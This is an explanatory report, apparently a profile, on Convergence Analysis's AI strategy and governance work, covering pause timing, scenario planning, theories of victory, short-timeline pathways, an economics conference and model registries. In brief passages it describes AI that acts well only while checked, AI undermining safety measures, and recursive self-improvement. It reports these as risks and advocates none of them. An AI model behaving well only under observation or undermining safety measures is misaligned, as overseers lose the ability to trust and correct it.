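Rozendal and colleagues encouraged researchers to publish any strategic ideas that weren't hazardous. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, replied on LessWrong that he had been doing this but had received little response from professional strategy researchers. He wondered whether they didn't read the site or didn't feel comfortable discussing strategy in public.

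Kristoffersson guessed it was a bit of both, and put much of it down to incentives, perceived gain and habit. Professionals didn't see LessWrong as their main peer group and were under no particular pressure to post there. Someone at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI could get quick feedback from colleagues.

Dai had also heard that people at such places were discussing AI strategy in private documents. He considered joining those discussions, persuading the participants to make them more public, or starting a separate public discussion. He favoured the third option if there were enough people and money and no serious information hazards, because groups that work in different ways have different blind spots. Rozendal agreed. He expected public discussion to bring wider feedback and let people without connections learn and contribute. He thought researchers could keep the hazardous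 parts in private drafts, but warned that his understanding of information hazards was limited and that his view might change drastically.

Another commenter thought public strategy work probably did more harm than good, since good work would run into information hazards and bad work would create confusion. Rozendal asked whether this applied to *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler's report on AI as a collection of services, which Rozendal considered good strategy research and safe to publish. The commenter replied that private work can still produce good public results, and doubted that public discussion had led to the report. Working privately and publishing the results seems a reasonable compromise, though it gives outsiders little chance to influence a report before it is finished. In a separate reply to Dai, a more optimistic commenter thought people could discuss the non-hazardous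 parts of strategy in public, and guessed that several partly independent teams, learning from one another, would work best.

If professionals stay quiet out of habit, they could publish more at little risk, but if they stay quiet because their ideas are dangerous, Dai's public forum might recreate the hazards they are trying to avoid. Kristoffersson's explanation, which he offered as a guess, supports openness.

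Kristoffersson's comments on funding and hiring also concern what outsiders are told. He proposed that funders publish statistics on why applications fail and, optionally, let applicants request some of their own scores by automated email. He thought funders could easily start with a few figures from their existing records, some of which would also help their own donors. He pointed out that grantmakers influence what people work on even when they reject them. Applicants who don't know why they were rejected may drop a good project or continue with a bad one.

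When discussing hiring beyond the AI safety in-group, Kristoffersson said candidates needn't know jargon such as "takeoff speed", as long as they understood that AI might develop fast. He thought in-group language can shut others out, and that people enjoy using it, even when ordinary words exist, because it shows that they belong. He warned job seekers that other employers might not share his preference.

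### Could an early push for a pause spoil a later one?

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most powerful AI models until it is safe to proceed. Elmore (2025) argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that people should stop debating exactly when AGI will arrive and choose plans that work under many timelines, such as a pause. Kristoffersson called robustness to timelines "a very important point", but wasn't sure it meant people should call their political representatives.

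In May 2025 Kristoffersson asked Elmore how she would answer Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, on whether pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it mattered most. His colleagues at Convergence have studied a moratorium as a theory of victory, but he didn't say what he thought the answer was.

Shulman had made the argument in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He expects progress to become much faster once AI can automate AI research. AI may also be able to undermine safety measures by then, so a few extra months would be very valuable. For example, a four-month pause would triple the time for safety work in a phase that would otherwise last two months, but would add only about 7% to five years of slower progress. Political support should also be stronger by then, because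 the danger would be more obvious.

An early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the opportunity to pause. It could also weaken the most careful developers, because the least worried companies would gain ground if only those worried about extinction stopped. The same could happen between countries. Shulman was more favourable to a binding agreement among all the great powers, but for the time being he preferred asking governments for other measures, such as more alignment research and better supervision of AI companies.

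Elmore replied that trying to time a pause was too clever, because people need time to get used to the idea, and a frightening AI incident will mainly help the cause if they already know that a pause could prevent such incidents. Elmore expected more conversation to add to PauseAI's political capital, not use it up.

Another commenter, Will Aldred, thought that winning a pause now would make future pauses more likely. He quoted the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who wrote that US presidents gain influence when they get laws through Congress. This is evidence against treating influence as a fixed stock, but a campaign that fails, or wins a pause that later looks pointless, may not gain influence this way.

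GideonF, a third commenter, doubted that governments would agree to a pause until the public cared much more about AI. That point would probably be close to the pivotal moment Shulman had in mind. Campaigning now would mainly prepare for that moment, though GideonF thought this approach carried real risks.

These replies address Kristoffersson's question better than Shulman's argument, which was mostly about the effects of pausing early rather than campaigning early. Elmore later wrote that Shulman had privately clarified that the objection was to unilateral pauses, which PauseAI doesn't advocate. But Shulman had also said in the interview that any willingness to pause would achieve more later. That reason applies to international pauses too.

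The commenter Denkenberger suggested campaigning now for a pause that would begin when AI reached an agreed threshold. Elmore rejected this, arguing that nobody can reliably time such a demand and that asking for an immediate pause is the clearest message.

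## What has Convergence found about the future of AI and how to govern it?

Kristoffersson thinks planners need to know more than when AGI will arrive. In an April 2025 comment on Elmore's post about timelines, he wrote that the proper question was "at what times will a number of things happen". He wanted to know which kinds of AI would exist at each stage, what technology would follow AGI, and how AI and the rest of the world would affect each other.

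Knowing when AGI will arrive isn't enough to plan for it. Suppose it arrives in 2032 as a single system in one company's data centre. A government could concentrate on securing the building and supervising the company. If AGI instead arrives that year as free software that thousands of firms run, that plan would achieve little, and the government would need rules for the firms and ways to detect misuse.

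The technical problem also depends on the kind of AI. Early writers on AI safety often discussed a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that is extremely intelligent but cares only about making paperclips. Kristoffersson thought other kinds of AI deserved attention too. He was optimistic about value learning, but still saw great danger if people couldn't verify that a far more intelligent system was acting in their interests. A system that knows what people want might still act against it, and might behave well only while people are checking.

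Elmore replied that nobody knows enough to plan around the kinds of AI that may exist. Elmore saw almost no chance of steering AI onto a safer technical path at this point, and so thought the useful work was to slow development and bring it under democratic oversight. Steering might become possible later, once that work had given people more time.

Other commenters split over this. One, tlevin, wanted better estimates because they would show whether the current US administration will make the main decisions, and whether the most powerful models will be similar enough to today's for current safety research to apply. David Manheim thought that a government facing 90% unemployment would need the same policies whether that happened in five years or seven. Both points seem right, since large differences in timing change plans but small ones mostly don't. Michael Dickens sided with Elmore because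 he thought slowing AI works in more possible futures than any other plan. But knowing that requires comparing the plans across those futures, which Convergence set out to do.

In another comment, Kristoffersson rated strategy and governance as the most valuable direct work on AI risk. He was warier of research on consciousness, which he called "a bit of a trap subject" because people use the word to mean several things, including self-awareness and moral status. He advised researchers to study one of these at a time, for a specific purpose.

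### How scenario planning works

*AI Clarity* (Bullock, Katzke and colleagues, 2024) sets out Convergence's method, scenario planning, which means preparing for several distinct plausible futures. Kristoffersson and his three co-authors chose it because forecasting had not settled the main disagreements. In a tournament reported by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, both thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. But the experts gave much higher probabilities, and months of debate did not bring the two groups to agreement.

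Scenario planners can start work without resolving such a disagreement. They choose parameters, such as when TAI arrives or how hard it is to make safe, combine different values of them into scenarios, and test each strategy in every scenario. Three parameters with three values each give 27 combinations, so planners have to pick out the ones that matter. Bullock and colleagues planned to concentrate on catastrophes in which TAI arrives within about ten years, and to look for moments when someone could still prevent them.

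They also listed ways their own work could do harm. Detailed scenarios might reveal faster routes to advanced AI or attract investors to it, so they planned to publish general insights and hold back technical details.

The method only postpones the argument about probabilities. Each strategy usually does well in some scenarios and badly in others, so whoever chooses a strategy must judge how likely each scenario is. That judgment is unnecessary if one strategy works best in every scenario.

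Convergence also set up the AI Scenarios Network in July 2024, with more than 30 researchers from different organisations. It described the network as the first coalition of its kind. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which took part while drafting its own AI scenarios, more modestly called it "an informal study group".

### What would count as success?

In *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, published in June 2024, Convergence Analysis argued that people working on AI governance should say what they are trying to reach as well as what they want to avoid. A theory of victory combines an "endgame", a state in which existential risk from AI is negligible, with a believable plan for getting there. The endgame should also leave humanity free to change its mind later. The post discusses three candidates:

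- Under a moratorium, countries agree to prevent AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely. They would need unprecedented cooperation and tight control over computing power.
- An "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency using AI, with the power to enforce safety on everyone else. A mistake in building it could trap humanity in a bad future.
- With defensive acceleration, developers advance protective uses of AI faster than harmful ones. Companies may have little incentive to do this, and it is hard to predict which uses a technology will have.

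The post compares these with early ideas about nuclear weapons. The US was the only nuclear power until 1949, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that it use its temporary superiority to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and argued for world government. AI may be harder to control than the bomb, since it has many peaceful uses and thieves can copy a trained model. But a country that builds AI may lose control of it, which gives even a selfish government a reason to hold back.

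Convergence asks for very low risk, but its numerical standard is surprisingly loose. The post says the expected time before an endgame fails should be several hundred or several thousand years. If the risk is the same every year, an expected time of 500 years means a 0.2% chance of failure each year, or about 18% over a century. Even an expected time of 1,000 years leaves a risk of nearly 10% per century.

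Convergence did not choose among the three. It suggested that others who can't choose should favour work that helps more than one of the three, such as raising public awareness of AI risk.

### Which strategy suits which future?

Six months later, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) used the scenario method to compare three nearer-term strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules give trustworthy developers an advantage, which they use to build defences against dangerous AI. Under strategic advantage, the US or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build TAI before its rivals. A global moratorium slows or stops the most advanced AI work everywhere.

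They varied two parameters. One was how long it takes to develop AI that can fully replace a human remote worker. The other was how difficult alignment is, or how hard it is to make powerful AI reliably do what people intend. The results were roughly as follows:

| Time until TAI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | Moratorium may be needed | Moratorium may be needed | Moratorium |
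| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Stronger forms of cooperation, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Martin and colleagues treated cooperative development as the default where it can work, because it concentrates power least and governments can still switch from it to a race or a moratorium. A country that has started a race will find it much harder to return to cooperation. Ending a moratorium could also be dangerous, because if chips had kept improving during it, developers could suddenly run new methods on much faster hardware.

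On this analysis, timelines affect what people should do. Kristoffersson's personal estimate in 2025 was about 10 years, which points towards cooperative development unless alignment is very hard. In March that year, within a few months of his estimate, Convergence's Impact Review said AGI or TAI might well arrive within five years, which points towards a race or a moratorium.

But the table is not a set of recommendations. Martin and colleagues assumed that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the strategies, which they admitted was unrealistic. They also thought a moratorium would be the hardest of the three to achieve.

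No one knows how hard alignment is, and planning for the most likely case may be a mistake. Suppose TAI is four years away, with a 90% chance that alignment is easy and a 10% chance that it is very hard. Suppose also that a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and the delay from a moratorium is a loss of 5. If racing leads to catastrophe whenever alignment is very hard, its expected loss is 10, twice that of the moratorium, so the moratorium is the better choice even though alignment is probably easy. Someone who thinks a moratorium would fail, or would permanently prevent useful AI, would use different numbers.

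Katzke soon argued against racing even on its supporters' assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) started from two premises that might motivate a US race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. But if both are true, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. Katzke and Futerman also expected a race to increase the risks of losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. If they are right, strategic advantage looks much worse, even where the table favours it.

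### Seven routes to TAI by 2035

*Pathways to short TAI timelines* (Qureshi, 2025) is about how soon TAI could arrive. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote the report with Convergence, reviewed the arguments for and against two mechanisms of rapid progress, then used them to build scenarios.

The first mechanism is compute scaling, in which developers make models more capable by training them with more computing power. For this to produce TAI by 2035, computing power must remain the main limit on progress, and developers must be able to get enough of it. Sceptics doubt both conditions, because developers might run short of data, money or electricity, or might need a new kind of algorithm.

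The other is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to improve AI. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, a company can run many of them at once to build better AI researchers, which then build better ones still. Whether this leads to TAI by 2035 depends on how soon it begins, how fast each step is, how long the process lasts and how far there is to go. Sceptics expect the easy improvements to run out. Qureshi thought they could reasonably doubt that progress would become explosive, but would find it harder to show that it would be too slow to reach TAI by 2035. If AI started doing this research within a few years, even steady progress might be enough.

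Five of the scenarios rely on these mechanisms:

| Scenario | Does compute scaling stall? | What leads to TAI by 2035? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No | Scaling alone |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Wider feedback, such as profits from AI paying for more computing power |
| New Spark | Yes | AI systems do research and keep progress at its current rate |
| New Engine | Yes | AI systems do research and speed progress up |
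| Dual Engine | No | Scaling and AI research together |

In the other two, developers find a new approach that gets them to TAI fairly quickly.

Qureshi argued that so many plausible routes should strengthen belief in short timelines. One reader asked whether seven "plausible"s add up to a "likely". The scenarios exclude one another, so their probabilities can be added, but seven scenarios at 5% each give 35%, while seven at 1% give 7%. The number of scenarios also depends on how finely one divides them. New Spark and New Engine differ only in how much AI research speeds things up, and counting them separately doesn't make either more likely. Qureshi agreed that numbers would help and had tried to build a model, but small changes in its inputs changed the results greatly. Qureshi saw the report mainly as a guide to the debate, and it works better as that than as evidence that TAI will arrive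 by 2035.

One of the sceptics' arguments had weakened by the time the report came out in February 2025. They had doubted that language models could become general enough for TAI, partly because the models did badly on a benchmark called ARC. Qureshi noted that OpenAI's o-series models had since made a breakthrough on it. The performance of one of them, o1, also suggested that developers can improve a model's results by giving it more computing power while it runs, as well as during training. They could then keep scaling this way if training reached a limit, unless that limit was a shortage of computing power.

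### What experts expected AI to do to the economy

In October 2024, Convergence and the forecasting platform Metaculus held Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston for economists, AI policy experts and forecasters. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025) counted 30 participants in *Conference Report*, while the Impact Review mentions 25 experts. The larger number may include some of the hosts.

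The participants considered three levels of AI in 2030. In Scenario 1, AI is a better version of the language models of 2024 and still acts only when instructed. In Scenario 2, it outperforms people on 95% of well-defined tasks but needs oversight and is worse at combining tasks. In Scenario 3, it matches or beats people at all cognitive work and can replace them in nearly every job.

On the first day, participants wrote about life in each scenario. On the second, five groups drew diagrams of cause and effect. For example, a diagram could trace how the regulation of AI drug testing changes the length of clinical trials, and how that affects productivity. Other groups studied the spread of AI between countries and industries, income inequality, developing countries and quality of life. Participants also made forecasts, but they based these on their own expectations about AI, not on the three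 scenarios.

Participants broadly agreed that the effects would be uneven and that owners of capital would gain most. Most expected the countries leading in AI to pull ahead. For Scenario 3, they described unemployment as high as 40% and governments paying everyone a basic income. Yet their forecasts for 2030 were modest, with 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians and a 2% rise in global unemployment.

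Cheng and colleagues explained the contrast by the time firms and institutions take to adopt new technology. Another possible reason is that participants didn't expect AI as powerful as Scenario 3 by 2030. Suppose unemployment would be 40% in Scenario 3 and 5% otherwise. Someone who gives Scenario 3 a 6% chance would then expect about 7% on average. A forecaster who reports the most likely figure instead of the average could give Scenario 3 a 30% chance and still answer 5%. The conference would have needed to ask the same forecasting questions under each scenario to tell these explanations apart.

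Participants disagreed most clearly about labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers instead of owners. In a debate, one side argued that AI would make workers more productive and that its larger effects would come after 2030. The other side thought AI was already shifting from helping workers to replacing them, for instance in call centres. Participants moved towards expecting a roughly stable share in 2030, partly because the internet had not changed it much, but they were very unsure about later years.

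Participants knew of many studies on what AI might do to the economy but few concrete policies for dealing with it. This finding led Convergence to work on the AGI Social Contract.

### A register of AI models

Convergence's governance work began with *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a survey comparing US, EU and Chinese rules on subjects including safety tests, cybersecurity and open-source AI. *AI Model Registries* (Cheng and Mckernon, 2024) presented the survey as a primer for policymakers and researchers. The survey was Convergence's most-read publication of 2024, but is now mainly of historical interest. By late 2025, US states were leading on AI regulation while the federal government took a limited role (Wu, 2025, *Techno-Federalism*). Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers,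 according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

While writing the survey, Convergence's staff noticed that few people had studied model registration. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that each country keep a central database of its most advanced models. Governments already keep such registries for medical devices, chemicals and products containing nuclear material. Registration lets a regulator know what exists and who is legally responsible for it.

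Developers would have to register a model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. They would record its size, the computing power used to train it, the amount and sources of its training data, and its general design. They would also report how they protect it from theft, what it can do, how it performed in tests, and how they monitor it after release. The government would keep sensitive details confidential. McKernon and colleagues did not want a licensing system, so registering would not require a developer to meet any safety standard.

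Enforcement of registration would rely mainly on customers. A bank, for example, would have to confirm that an advanced model was registered before using it, so an unregistered developer would lose business. Governments could also fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover. The duty on customers is clever because it could work even when the developer is abroad and hard to fine.

Under the proposal, however, a company would not have to register a powerful model that it trains and uses only internally. In Qureshi's scenarios of recursive improvement, AI systems do their most important work inside the companies that build them, so a government could miss the models it most needs to know about.

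### Did the proposals influence regulation?

Convergence's Impact Review claims that this work affected rules in the US and the EU. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed making companies report on their largest AI models and computing clusters. The review says that Convergence's advice "directly informed" the proposed rule, but elsewhere it says only that Convergence consulted on the rule.

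The dates support the weaker description. The bureau published its proposal on 11 September 2024 and then invited comments. The registry report came out on 7 October, according to *Convergence Analysis (org)*, LessWrong's dated list of the group's posts. The published report therefore can't have shaped the proposal, though earlier conversations might have. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

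In March 2025, Convergence said that the EU's draft Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to following the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, contained its recommendations and language. The final version, published that July, asks developers to document much of what the registry would record, including a model's size, computing power and data sources. But many others had proposed similar requirements, and the review doesn't identify the passages that came from Convergence. It's plausible that Convergence had some influence on the Code, but the extent is unknown.

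Convergence also worked with researchers from other think tanks on a registry for AI chips. According to the review, the idea reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee through Congressman Michael McCaul but went no further.

### Government control without ownership

The reporting rule was one way for the US government to gain some control over AI companies. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expected the government to use many such measures, and to add more as national security concerns grew. They expected the line between regulating companies and nationalising them to blur, with the government taking full ownership only as a last resort. They meant this as a prediction, not a recommendation.

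For example, the government could first require companies to report large training runs, then require security checks for staff who can access the models, and finally demand a veto over new releases. Shareholders would still own the companies, but officials would make some of the most important decisions. In a reply to a critic on LessWrong, a co-author of *Soft Nationalization* drew the same distinction between owning frontier AI and controlling it, and added that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

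The end of the reporting rule suggests that government control won't simply grow step by step, because a new president can remove earlier measures. But national security pressure returned in early 2026, when the Department of War and Anthropic came into conflict over military use of AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* credits the dispute with bringing the question of nationalisation to public attention. The dispute fits Cheng and Katzke's prediction fairly well, since a government can seek control over how the military uses a company's AI without owning the company.
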